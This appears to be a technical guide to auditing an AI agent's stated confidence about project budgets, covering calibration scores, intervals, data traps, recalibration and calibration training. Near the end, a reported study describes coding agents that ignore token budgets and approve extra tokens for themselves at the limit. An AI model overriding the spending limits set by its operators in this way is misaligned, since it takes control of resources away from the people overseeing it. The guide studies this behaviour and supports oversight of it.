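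If an agent recorded the outcomes, the reviewer needs to check some of them herself. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against running statistical tests directly on a language model's verdicts, even when they mostly agree with people's. He proposes estimating the model's bias from a smaller set of human verdicts and correcting for it. Suppose an agent marks 32 of 40 claims as true, or 80%. The reviewer checks a random 15, of which the agent marked 12 as true, and finds that only 10 of the 15 were true. The agent overstated the share of true claims in that sample by 2/15, or about 0.13, so the corrected estimate for all 40 is 0.80 − 0.13 = 0.67. Ceiling claims don't need this correction if the outcome comes straight from the ledger.

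All forty settled claims here are of one type. Claims about duration or about whether a script works belong in separate groups.

### Computing the scores

| Stated confidence | Claims | Came true | Share true | Gap | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 12 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 12 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.81 = 6.60 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 7 | 0.583 | 0.117 | 7 × 0.09 + 5 × 0.49 = 3.08 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 3 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.25 = 2.00 |
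| All | 40 | 22 | 0.550 | 0.210 | 11.68 |

The last row comes from these calculations:

mean confidence = (20 × 0.9 + 12 × 0.7 + 8 × 0.5)/40 = 30.4/40 = 0.76

base rate = 22/40 = 0.55

overconfidence = 0.76 − 0.55 = 0.21

The ECE weights each gap by the size of its group:

ECE = (20/40) × 0.300 + (12/40) × 0.117 + (8/40) × 0.125 = 0.21

The ECE equals the overconfidence because the agent's stated confidence was too high at all three levels. If it had been too low at one of them, the ECE would be larger than the overconfidence.

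Brier score = 11.68/40 = 0.292

A forecaster who always stated the base rate, 55% of these budgets holding, would have scored 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The agent did worse at 0.292, which gives it a skill score of 1 − 0.292/0.2475 = −0.18. The comparison is a little harsh because nobody knew the 55% in advance.

To calculate the AUROC, the reviewer pairs each of the 22 true claims with each of the 18 false ones, giving 396 pairs. Of the false claims, eight have a confidence of 0.9, five have 0.7 and five have 0.5.

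| True claims | False claims with lower confidence | Pairs ranked correctly | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 at 0.9 | 10 | 120 | 12 × 8 = 96 |
| 7 at 0.7 | 5 | 35 | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| 3 at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Total | | 155 | 146 |

AUROC = (155 + ½ × 146)/396 = 228/396 ≈ 0.58

The agent's confidence would have been little help to a manager deciding which budgets to check. Checking the eight with the lowest confidence would have found five of the 18 that failed, compared with an average of 3.6 for eight chosen at random.

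### Splitting the Brier score into three terms

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a decomposition in 1973 that shows how much of a Brier score comes from miscalibration and how much from poor discrimination. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra, using the same formula that showed the Brier score to be proper. For a group of claims at confidence p, of which a share q came true, the average squared difference is

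(p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

For the claims at 0.9, this is 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.33, which matches 6.60/20. The first part measures miscalibration. The second remains even if the agent states exactly the right probability for the group, and it is smaller when the groups' success rates differ more from one another. Averaging over all the groups gives the split that Liptay and colleagues used for forecasts of world events, with reliability and resolution in place of their terms "calibration" and "refinement":

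Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

| Term | Formula | Value in this log |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Σ (n_g/N) × (p_g − q_g)² | 0.5 × 0.300² + 0.3 × 0.117² + 0.2 × 0.125² = 0.052 |
| Resolution | Σ (n_g/N) × (q_g − b)² | 0.5 × 0.050² + 0.3 × 0.033² + 0.2 × 0.175² = 0.008 |
| Uncertainty | b × (1 − b) | 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 |

Here n_g is the number of claims in group g, p_g is their stated confidence, q_g is the share that came true, and b is the base rate. The result is 0.052 − 0.008 + 0.2475 = 0.292 after rounding.

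Despite its name, reliability is a penalty, so zero is best. The claims at 0.9 contribute 0.045 of the 0.052. Resolution is a reward for sorting claims into groups with different success rates, whatever probabilities the agent gives them. It would have been 0.2475 here if every group had contained only true claims or only false ones, so 0.008 is very low. Uncertainty depends on the claims, not the agent, and is highest, at 0.25, when half of the claims come true.

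Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, calls a forecast useful if its resolution exceeds its reliability term, which means it scores better than always stating the base rate. One exaggerated category can be enough to make a forecast fail this test. In Siegert's artificial example, a forecaster states the right probability for five of six kinds of event but claims certainty for the sixth, which happens 55% of the time. The reliability term is 0.034 and the resolution is 0.029, so always stating the base rate would have scored better.

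Both terms tend to come out too high in small samples, because chance alone moves the groups' success rates away from the stated confidence and from one another. Siegert gives a correction by Ferro and Fricker (2012), which subtracts the following amount from both:

(1/N) × Σ (true claims × false claims)/(n_g × (n_g − 1))

For this log, it is (96/380 + 35/132 + 15/56)/40 = 0.020. A smaller adjustment for the base rate adds 0.006 to the resolution. The corrected reliability is 0.033 and the corrected resolution is −0.006. True resolution can't be negative, so the log is best read as containing no evidence of discrimination beyond chance.

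Resolution also does not measure direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time has the highest possible resolution, because its forecasts separate the outcomes perfectly. That forecaster's AUROC would be 0, which is one reason to compute both measures.

Another decomposition, by Yates (1982), shows how much of the problem is a uniform exaggeration. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) recommends it as easier to understand, partly because it gives overall bias a term of its own. With some of its terms combined, it is

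Brier score = overconfidence² + variance of confidence − 2 × covariance + b × (1 − b)

The covariance measures how far confidence and outcomes rise together. The values here are 0.0441 + 0.0244 − 0.0240 + 0.2475 = 0.292. Variation in the agent's confidence added 0.0244 to the score and the covariance term subtracted 0.0240, so varying its confidence gained the agent nothing. Overconfidence added 0.0441, which is almost all of the gap between the agent's score and the 0.2475 it would have scored by always forecasting the base rate. In this log, the agent was heavily overconfident, and its confidence did little to distinguish bad estimates from good ones.

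Other agents show different combinations of ECE and AUROC. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of estimating whether agents had completed their tasks. On software repairs, a method based on a second model's token probabilities had an ECE of only 0.10 but an AUROC of 0.47, because its estimates stayed close to the average success rate. Asking Qwen-3.8 27B directly gave a worse ECE, 0.18, but a better AUROC, 0.66. On business tasks, asking GPT-5.6 Sol directly gave poor results on both measures, with an ECE of 0.58 and an AUROC of 0.50.

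### What forty entries can show

Twelve successes out of 20 could come from an agent whose claims at 0.9 hold more or less often than 60% of the time. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. At the 95% level, it contains every rate r for which

|observed share − r| ≤ 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r)/n)

To test the agent's 0.9, the reviewer sets r to 0.9 and n to 20. The right side is then 0.13, but the observed share differs from 0.9 by 0.30, so the interval excludes 0.9. For the claims at 0.7, the right side is 0.26 and the difference is 0.12, so the interval includes 0.7.

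| Stated confidence | Came true | Wilson 95% interval | Includes the stated confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 of 20 | 0.39–0.78 | No |
| 0.7 | 7 of 12 | 0.32–0.81 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 3 of 8 | 0.14–0.69 | Yes |
| All (mean 0.76) | 22 of 40 | 0.40–0.69 | No |

If the agent's 0.9 were accurate, 12 or fewer of 20 claims would come true in about one of every 2,400 such logs. If its 0.7 were accurate, 7 or fewer of 12 claims would come true more than a quarter of the time. The log is therefore strong evidence against the 0.9 but almost no evidence about the 0.7. If the share of 0.7 claims that came true stayed at 58%, the reviewer would need about 60 of them before the interval excluded 0.7.

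Small differences in confidence take far more data to detect. The Behavioural Insights Team cites Mellers and colleagues (2016), who found that events the best human forecasters rated 68% likely happened more often than events they rated 63% likely. A log would need roughly 1,400 entries at each of those confidence levels to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

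Even if the six claims without outcomes had all come true, the share that came true would be only 18 of 26, or 69%, and the interval would still exclude 0.9.

The discrimination result is less certain. If confidence were unrelated to outcomes, an AUROC of 0.58 or higher would occur about one time in five. A log with 18 failures also can't rule out a true AUROC of 0.7, so the reviewer should report that she found no clear discrimination, not that the agent has none.

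Statisticians disagree about which interval to use for evaluations of language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the standard one, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This assumes a large number of questions, which few conviction logs will have. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object that the interval is too narrow for small samples. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and intervals made by resampling the data (the bootstrap) also did badly. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones came close to 95% even in much smaller samples. The choice of interval matters most when nearly every claim comes true. If all 20 claims at 0.9 had held, the standard interval would run from 1 to 1, which implies certainty, while the Wilson interval would run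 from 0.84 to 1 and still include 0.9.

These problems don't end at a particular sample size. Arawjo's software does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items, a cutoff that he says his simulations only loosely support. It would give no interval for the claims at 0.7 or 0.5 in this log.

An ECE from a small group needs extra caution because it averages the sizes of the gaps, so chance errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, illustrate this with two points on a calibration curve. Where the true gap is 1 percentage point, the estimated gap averages 2.5. The bias is smaller where the true gap is 4.5 points, with an average estimate of 4.7, because chance seldom reverses the sign of a large gap.

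A perfectly calibrated agent with 20, 12 and 8 claims at this log's three confidence levels would have an average ECE of about 0.085. With a quarter as many claims at each level, the average would be 0.17. A reviewer comparing a department that ran ten projects with one that ran forty could therefore conclude that the agent is worse calibrated for the smaller department when there is no difference. Sadatsafavi and colleagues make the same point about medical models and small groups of patients. Small samples don't inflate the signed gap between mean confidence and base rate in this way, so it is safer for comparing groups of different sizes.

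### Traps in the log

Scores can be correct for the entries in a log and still misrepresent the agent. The reviewer can look for signs of six common problems.

| Trap | Sign in the data |
|---|---|
| The log leaves out cancelled plans | More project requests than entries, or gaps in the entry numbers |
| One project supplies many entries | Outcomes within each project are nearly all alike |
| Teams spend up to the estimate | Final costs bunch just below the ceiling |
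| The model changed during the period | The share of true claims jumps at the date of the change |
| Someone added easy claims | The base rate rises and the uncertainty term falls between reviews |
| Someone chose the groups after seeing the outcomes | Odd boundaries, or boundaries that differ from the last review |

Cancelled plans can distort a calibration review because companies often cancel projects that are going badly. Suppose an agent states 0.9 confidence in each of 30 budgets, and the company cancels ten of the projects after high early invoices. Of the remaining 20, 18 stay within their ceilings, so the log shows a 90% success rate and the agent looks perfectly calibrated. If eight of the cancelled projects would have gone over, the share within budget would have been (18 + 2)/30 = 67%, and the agent was overconfident by 23 percentage points.

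The reviewer can't know what the cancelled projects would have cost, but she can work out the lowest and highest possible shares. The share would be 18/30 = 60% if all ten had gone over, and 28/30 = 93% if none had. An honest report gives that range. The early invoices may show which end is more likely.

Several entries from one project provide less evidence than the same number from separate projects. Suppose the 20 claims at 0.9 had come from five projects with four claims each, and every claim held in three projects and failed in the other two. The total is still 12 of 20, but the reviewer has effectively observed three successes in five. If the 0.9 were accurate, three or fewer successes in five would occur about 8% of the time, so this result is no longer strong evidence of overconfidence.

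Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 3.05 times as large when the calculation allowed for questions sharing a passage as when it treated all questions as independent. But Miller's adjustment relies on having many groups, and Bowyer and colleagues found that it gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. With only five projects, the simplest approach is to score one claim from each, chosen by a rule set in advance.

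A budget can also influence the cost it is supposed to predict. Contractors who know that the company has approved $48,000 may add work until they reach that amount, and a manager may cut features to avoid going over. In both cases, the claim comes true without showing that the agent forecast well. If the agent's central estimate was $40,000, about half of such projects should cost less than that. If most totals in the log fall between $47,000 and $48,000, that suggests people were adjusting the work to fit the budget.

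Even an accurate average can mislead if the model changed during the period it covers. Suppose that an old version made ten of the 20 claims at 0.9 and got four right, while its replacement made the other ten and got eight right. The pooled rate of 60% matches neither version's. The new version's interval runs from 0.49 to 0.94, which includes 0.9, so its stated confidence may be accurate. But if the versions were equally good, a difference at least this large in the new one's favour would still occur about 8% of the time, so the reviewer can't be sure that the replacement is better. King and colleagues note that records with known outcomes can go out of date as models, tools and working environments change. A review should therefore give the version and dates it covers.

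Easy claims can improve every score at once, for example if someone adds 40 claims such as "the contractors will invoice in dollars", all at 0.99 confidence and all true.

| | Original 40 claims | With 40 easy claims |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.292 | 0.146 |
| Score for always stating the base rate | 0.2475 | 0.174 |
| Skill score | −0.18 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.85 |

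The cost forecasts are exactly as bad as before, but Bernstein's guide would now rate the log "acceptable" instead of "miscalibrated", because the guide's limit is a fixed Brier score of 0.15. The AUROC is also misleading, since it now mainly shows that the agent can tell trivial claims from budget claims. A reviewer can detect the addition from the uncertainty term. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) describes this term as the inherent difficulty of the prediction problem, so a sharp fall means that the claims became easier. Scoring each type of claim separately removes the effect.

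Choosing groups after the outcomes are known can hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose nine of ten claims at 0.6 come true and five of ten at 0.8. The first group is underconfident by 0.3 and the second is overconfident by 0.3, so the ECE is 0.30. Merged into one group, the claims have a mean confidence of 0.7 and a 70% success rate, so the ECE is zero. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew calibration charts of the same rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width groups, and the three charts looked drastically different.

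When an agent uses only a few confidence levels, as in this log, each level can be its own group. For more varied numbers, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) found in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* that groups with equal numbers of entries gave more accurate estimates of calibration error than groups of equal width. Dimitriadis and colleagues use an algorithm to choose the groups. They assume that claims made with more confidence come true at least as often as claims made with less, so the algorithm merges neighbouring levels when the data don't fit that pattern. In the forty-claim log, the share of claims that came true rises with confidence, from 0.375 to 0.583 to 0.600, so the algorithm would keep all three levels separate.

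The same caution applies to dividing a log by department, contractor or month. Among 20 groups of well-calibrated claims, about one will by chance have a 95% interval that excludes the stated confidence. A pattern that the reviewer notices only after trying many divisions still needs testing on the next period's entries.

### Finding out why claims failed

The eight false claims at 0.9 account for 6.48 of the 11.68 total Brier points, so the reviewer should read them first. A claim that a cost will stay within its ceiling can fail because the central estimate was too low, the interval around it was too narrow, or an unlikely event happened that the forecast had allowed for.

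A single miss seldom shows which of these was responsible. For example, a final cost of $56,000 against an interval of $34,000–48,000 could result from any of the three. The reviewer can learn more from where all 20 final costs fell, including those of the projects that stayed within budget. If the ceiling is the upper end of an 80% interval, sound forecasts should produce roughly the counts in the first column below. The other two columns show invented logs, each with eight misses.

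| Final cost | Sound forecasts | Central estimates too low | Intervals too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the interval | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| In the interval, below the central estimate | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| In the interval, above the central estimate | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Above the ceiling | 2 | 8 | 8 |

When the central estimates are too low, most projects cost more than estimated, even those that stay under the ceiling. Of the 20 projects in the second column, 17 did, which would happen only about 0.1% of the time if costs were equally likely to fall above or below the estimate. When only the intervals are too narrow, the costs divide evenly around the central estimate, but too many fall outside the interval at both ends. Both problems can occur together, and a log of only yes-or-no claims can't distinguish them.

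Some misses need no special explanation. An agent that is right 90% of the time when it logs 0.9 will still miss two of 20 such estimates on average, and will miss four or more about 13% of the time. If it misses eight, the reviewer can say that this is about six more than expected, but can't identify which six are the excess.

Good judgement can also lead to a bad result when the information is wrong. The Behavioural Insights Team gives the example of a policymaker who carefully weighs the evidence on a new virus but has flawed data. Likewise, a migration agent may have reasoned well from a record count that the IT department got wrong. The agent still has to allow for such errors in its confidence. If a third of the record counts it receives are wrong, it shouldn't log 0.9 confidence in a budget that depends on one.

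A reviewer can examine a miss by dividing the claim into the parts that all had to be true and checking what evidence the agent had for each. King and colleagues use this method to estimate an agent's chance of success after a run. They label each piece of evidence by whether it supports a part, undermines it or leaves it unverified, and they say agents often fail by stopping before confirming that an action worked. For the $48,000 claim, three quotes supported the contractors' rates. The agent had not verified that the database held at most 2 million records, and it had no evidence about the cost of correcting faulty records by hand. Past invoices might have revealed that cost, but no document would have predicted a contractor's sudden bankruptcy.

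A reviewer who knows that a project overran will usually find something that looks like a cause. To avoid this, she can mix the eight misses with eight of the claims at 0.9 that came true, hide the outcomes, and have a colleague note what each plan lacked. Suppose the agent had consulted no past invoices for seven of the eight misses and two of the eight successes. If missing invoices had nothing to do with the outcomes, a difference at least that large would occur about 2% of the time. If the successful plans lacked past invoices just as often as the misses, the reviewer would need to look for another explanation.

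### Writing the finding

The finding should let someone who has never seen the log judge how much to rely on it. If the final costs followed the second column above, it could read:

> This review covers 46 claims that a project's cost would stay within its ceiling. All were due between January and June 2027 and came from the same model release and prompt. Six have no outcome, because the company cancelled four projects and two ledgers are incomplete. Mean confidence was 0.76, but 22 of the other 40 claims came true (55%, 95% interval 40–69%). At 0.9 confidence, 12 of 20 came true (60%, 95% interval 39–78%). If the six claims without outcomes had all come true, the figure at 0.9 would be 18 of 26. Of the 20 projects at 0.9, 17 cost more than the central estimate. There are too few claims at 0.7 and 0.5 to judge those levels, and there is no clear sign that the agent was more confident about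 safe budgets than risky ones.

An ECE of 0.21 alone wouldn't show the direction of the error, so a manager couldn't tell whether to expect overruns. The next reviewer can also use the counts to combine both periods and calculate new intervals, if the model and prompt haven't changed.

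## Correcting estimates and setting thresholds after a review

In the forty-entry log, budgets that the agent logged at 0.9 held only 60% of the time. The quickest remedy is for people to correct the agent's numbers without changing the agent. The next time it logs 0.9 for a budget, the reviewer writes 0.6 beside it, and the manager plans with the 0.6.

The log should keep both the agent's original number and the corrected one, but the agent shouldn't see the corrected one. If it did, it might lower its own confidence, as some models did when their failed contracts stayed in context, and the reviewer would then be adjusting numbers that no longer needed correction.

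### Corrections that use only the log

Observed frequencies are unreliable when there are few entries. If an agent has made three claims at 0.8 and all of them came true, the observed frequency is 100%, which nobody should plan with. Shrinkage pulls such a frequency towards a more stable number, such as the base rate:

corrected probability = (k + m × b)/(n + m)

Here k of the n claims at that level came true, b is the base rate, and m is the weight given to the base rate. With m at 10 and a base rate of 0.55, three out of three becomes 0.65, while 12 out of 20 becomes 0.58, close to the observed 0.60. The reviewer could also shrink towards the agent's stated confidence, which treats the agent as right until there is evidence otherwise in the log. For the 20 claims, made at 0.9, that would give 0.70. The base rate is the better choice here because the log had no clear evidence that the agent's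 confidence separated safe budgets from risky ones.

An agent that uses many different numbers may have only one or two entries at each. Platt scaling gets around this by fitting one curve to all the entries:

log(c/(1 − c)) = A + B × log(p/(1 − p))

Here p is the stated confidence and c is the corrected one. Software finds the A and B that make the recorded outcomes most likely, which for this log are about −0.23 and 0.32. A value of B below 1 pulls extreme confidences towards the middle, and a negative A lowers all of them. Isotonic regression replaces each stated confidence with the observed frequency at that level, after merging neighbouring levels whose frequencies are out of order. Dimitriadis and colleagues use the same merging to choose groups. The frequencies for this log's three levels are already in order, so they don't change.

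| Stated confidence | Observed frequency and isotonic regression | Shrunk towards the base rate | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

These corrections are based on outcomes already logged, so only the next period's entries can test them. Even if the agent had stated the observed frequencies from the start, its Brier score would have been about 0.24 instead of 0.292, which is only slightly better than the 0.2475 from always stating the base rate.

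The improvement is so small because neither method creates discrimination. Platt scaling keeps the claims in the same order as long as B is positive, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. Isotonic regression never reverses the agent's order, so at most it can replace a wrong order with a tie. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) give an example from agents answering graduate-level science questions. They used the token probabilities of an agent's last step as its confidence and applied temperature scaling, which is Platt scaling without the A. The ECE fell from 0.424 to 0.139, but the AUROC barely changed, from 0.614 to 0.610.

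### Wider cost ceilings

A reviewer can correct a cost ceiling without using the agent's confidence at all. She divides the actual cost of each finished project by the agent's central estimate. Suppose 19 projects gave these ratios, in order:

0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05, 1.05, 1.10, 1.15, 1.20, 1.25, 1.25, 1.30, 1.40, 1.45, 1.55, 1.70, 2.10

The 18th smallest ratio is 1.70, so a new migration estimated at $40,000 gets a ceiling of 1.70 × $40,000 = $68,000, which should hold with 90% probability. This method is conformal prediction, which also corrected the small models' intervals in FermiEval. The agent would usually set the ceiling at $48,000, a ratio of 1.20, but only 11 of the 19 projects stayed within that ratio. The middle ratio, 1.15, suggests a central estimate of $46,000.

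The 90% follows from counting. With the new project there are 20 ratios, and if nothing sets it apart from the others, its ratio is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 20. It exceeds the 18th smallest past ratio only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20. For n past projects and an allowed failure rate α, the rank to use is

(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With eight projects, a 90% ceiling would have to be the ninth smallest of eight ratios, so no finite ceiling comes with the guarantee. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) uses the same n + 1 rule to decide when a model should decline to answer, and its threshold also becomes infinite when there are too few past errors.

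The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 19 projects the company might have had. About one set in twelve would, by chance, produce a ceiling that holds for fewer than 80% of future projects.

The counting assumes exchangeability, which *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same when past and future scores are reordered. A new model violates this assumption because the 19 ratios describe the old model's errors. The $68,000 ceiling will be too low if the new model underestimates costs more severely, and it will tie up money needlessly if the new model doesn't underestimate them. A new kind of project also violates the assumption. Nineteen migrations between ordinary databases provide little evidence about moving records off a 40-year-old mainframe.

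Using the ceiling can also make it unreliable. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that its guarantee may fail once a system acts on updated safety margins, because the new behaviour changes later scores. Similarly, contractors who learn that $68,000 is available may add work until the job costs that much.

Some statistical methods relax the assumption, but they need more data than most companies will have. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to past questions that resemble the new ones. The weighting improved coverage where the old and new questions differed most, but it needs enough examples from the new domain to measure the difference.

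Another approach adjusts the bound after every result. Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, predict an upper limit on the number of steps an agent will need to complete a task. They build on a rule by Gibbs and Candès (2021):

τ(next) = τ + η × (α − e)

Here τ is the predicted probability that a run will exceed its limit, and it is used to set that limit. The value e is 1 if the last run exceeded its limit and 0 otherwise, and η controls how fast τ adjusts. With α at 0.1, a run that exceeds its limit lowers τ by 0.9η, which raises later limits, and a run that stays within its limit raises τ by 0.1η. Nine runs within their limits therefore cancel one that exceeds its limit, and the limits settle where about one run in ten exceeds them.

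The rule depends on whether each limit held, but this may remain unknown if someone stops a run early. Lotan and colleagues therefore choose at random which runs to continue, with a known probability, and weight the results to account for the runs that were stopped. If they continue a quarter of the runs, each miss they observe counts four times. In tests on software repairs and medical document searches, uncorrected limits held less often than the intended 90%. The simpler weighted rule set limits wider than necessary, so they held more than 90% of the time, while the full method came closer to 90% with tighter limits. The guarantee applies to the average over a stream of tasks, not to any single task. The method would suit an agent's own running costs, but not the cost of a project such as a migration, because a company won't finish a cancelled project just to collect data.

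### When to pay for a check

Suppose an independent review of a budget costs $1,500 and prevents an overrun that would cost $10,000. The manager should order the review when the expected loss exceeds its price:

(1 − p) × $10,000 > $1,500, which means p < 0.85

In general, the threshold is 1 − (cost of a review)/(average loss it prevents per overrun). If reviews caught only 60% of the overruns, they would prevent an average loss of $6,000 per overrun, and the threshold would fall to 0.75.

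A budget logged at 0.9 is not reviewed because 0.9 is above the 0.85 threshold, but it would be if the estimate were corrected to 0.6. At 0.6, the expected loss is $4,000, not the $1,000 implied by the agent's number. Reviewing all 20 budgets logged at 0.9 would have cost $30,000 and prevented eight overruns totaling $80,000.

This decision doesn't require an exact correction. The Wilson interval for the claims at 0.9 ran from 0.39 to 0.78, entirely below the threshold.

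However, the corrected probabilities for 0.7 and 0.5 are also below 0.85, so the manager would now pay to review every budget. To save money on reviews, she needs something other than the agent's confidence to identify the safe budgets.

Once budget reviews begin, the log needs a field showing which budgets were reviewed. A review that prevents an overrun makes the agent's claim come true. Whoever does the next calibration review could therefore find that claims at 0.9 now hold 90% of the time and wrongly conclude that the agent has improved.

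### Who should apply the threshold

An agent might not apply such a threshold to its own work. The evidence comes from Ramp's own study, *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*. Ramp sells software for controlling business spending, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that spending should be controlled from outside the agent.

Ramp gave a GPT-5.4 coding agent 50,000 tokens for each SWE-bench Verified task and showed it a running count of how many remained. Across more than 14,000 messages from several model families, no agent mentioned the budget. Behaviour did not change when the prompt tied the agent's grade to token efficiency. Agents also had a tool for requesting more budget, but never used it in over 5,000 turns. When the software forced a decision at the limit, the agent approved extra tokens for itself 97% of the time if approval was the default, and 79% of the time if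 the prompt presented both options neutrally.

Ramp then gave the decision to a separate model that saw the task, the files changed and the tests run. Ramp used 100 tasks that had reached the token limit, half of which would succeed with more tokens. Approving a task scored 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, while refusing always scored ½, so the right threshold for approval was a 50% chance of success.

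| Information given to the separate model | Correct decisions, range over six models |
|---|---|
| State of the work only | 49–67% |
| Also that about half of such tasks succeed | 52–62% |
| Also the probability for this task | 100% |
| Also a colleague's correct advice | 64–100% |
| Also a colleague's wrong advice | 6–52% |

The 100% is less impressive than it looks, because the models only had to compare a reliable probability with ½. Ramp describes that probability as perfect foresight. Telling the models that half of the tasks succeed couldn't have helped much, because at exactly 50% the two choices are worth the same. Ramp also writes that four of the six models approved "in almost every case", but its accuracy figures imply that they approved between half and two-thirds of the tasks.

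The models could apply a threshold but couldn't reliably work out the probability, and most of them gave in to bad advice. For a conviction log, ordinary software can compare a corrected probability of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.85, and a note that the head of IT is keen to proceed won't change the result.

### Training agents to report better confidence

The methods so far take the agent's confidence as it is. A developer who can train the model may be able to improve it. Ordinary training on questions with known answers pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a justified answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty, in a method they call RLCR:

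reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0 and q is the model's stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p − p × (1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

The table compares two versions of a model with 7 billion parameters. One was trained on HotpotQA with some of the necessary paragraphs removed from many of the questions, and the other received ordinary training.

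| | Ordinary training | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE, HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC, HotpotQA | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| ECE, six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, six other datasets | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Unlike recalibration, training improved discrimination. Asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, a summary for general readers, reports a reduction in calibration error of up to 90%, which matches the HotpotQA result. On unfamiliar datasets the reduction was closer to half, leaving an ECE of 0.21, the same as the forty-entry log's. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also trains with a Brier reward and has the model state its confidence during its reasoning.

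These rewards apply to single answers, but a plan succeeds or fails long after the agent states its confidence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter agent state its confidence at every step of household tasks in ALFWorld, and during training scored each statement against whether the whole attempt succeeded. Over all steps, the ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, and task success did not fall.

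Hathidara points out that much of that drop came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's mean confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. An agent that always stated 5.7% confidence would have had an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054.

Discrimination over the first three steps did improve, with the AUROC rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56–66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49%. The agent had become better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In TextWorld, a second text-based environment, training did make it better at telling them apart, but only early in the run. A manager with forty budgets needs the agent to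 recognise hard tasks at the outset, but nobody has tried this training on budgets.

### Calibrators that read the whole run

A separate program can also estimate the chance of success from the record of a run. Zhang and colleagues calculate 48 features from the token probabilities, such as how they change between steps, how much they vary within a step, and how many steps the agent took, then fit a simple statistical model to a few hundred finished runs with known outcomes. On the graduate-level science questions, the model's estimates had an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.45 and 0.59 for stated confidence. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, the ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.03 but the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64, so the improvement came mainly from matching the agent's low overall success rate.

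*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) instead predicts success from the model's internal states. One of its two methods measures how far the state moves from step to step. The other averages the states at the moments when the agent chose an action and trains a small classifier, or probe, to predict success from that average. A Platt curve turns the probe's score into a probability. With three open coding models and three kinds of task, one of the two methods had the best AUROC and Brier score in all nine combinations. For the largest model's database queries, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.74 for the program by Zhang and colleagues. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the comparison didn't include stated confidence.

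Confidence reasoning graphs break success into smaller claims and attach evidence to each, using only the text of a run. A language model estimates the probability of each claim separately, and the method multiplies the results. King and colleagues report a cost of $0.04–0.07 per estimate. With Qwen-3.8 27B as the estimator, the ECE on three benchmarks was between 0.09 and 0.13, compared with 0.18 to 0.49 when they asked the same model directly.

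The graphs' ranking, measured by AUROC, was worse on software repairs (0.57 against 0.66) and about the same on the other two benchmarks. When the model was shown the finished graph and asked for one overall number, the ECE stayed at 0.35 on a development set. Scoring the claims separately and multiplying the scores reduced it to 0.10. Multiplying several numbers below 1 always lowers the result, so it would correct an overconfident model even if the separate scores added no new information. The list of claims that the evidence doesn't support may be more useful to the manager than the overall number.

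| Method | What it needs | Can a planner who holds only a log use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency, Platt scaling, isotonic regression | Settled entries | Yes |
| Conformal ceilings | Estimates and actual costs | Yes |
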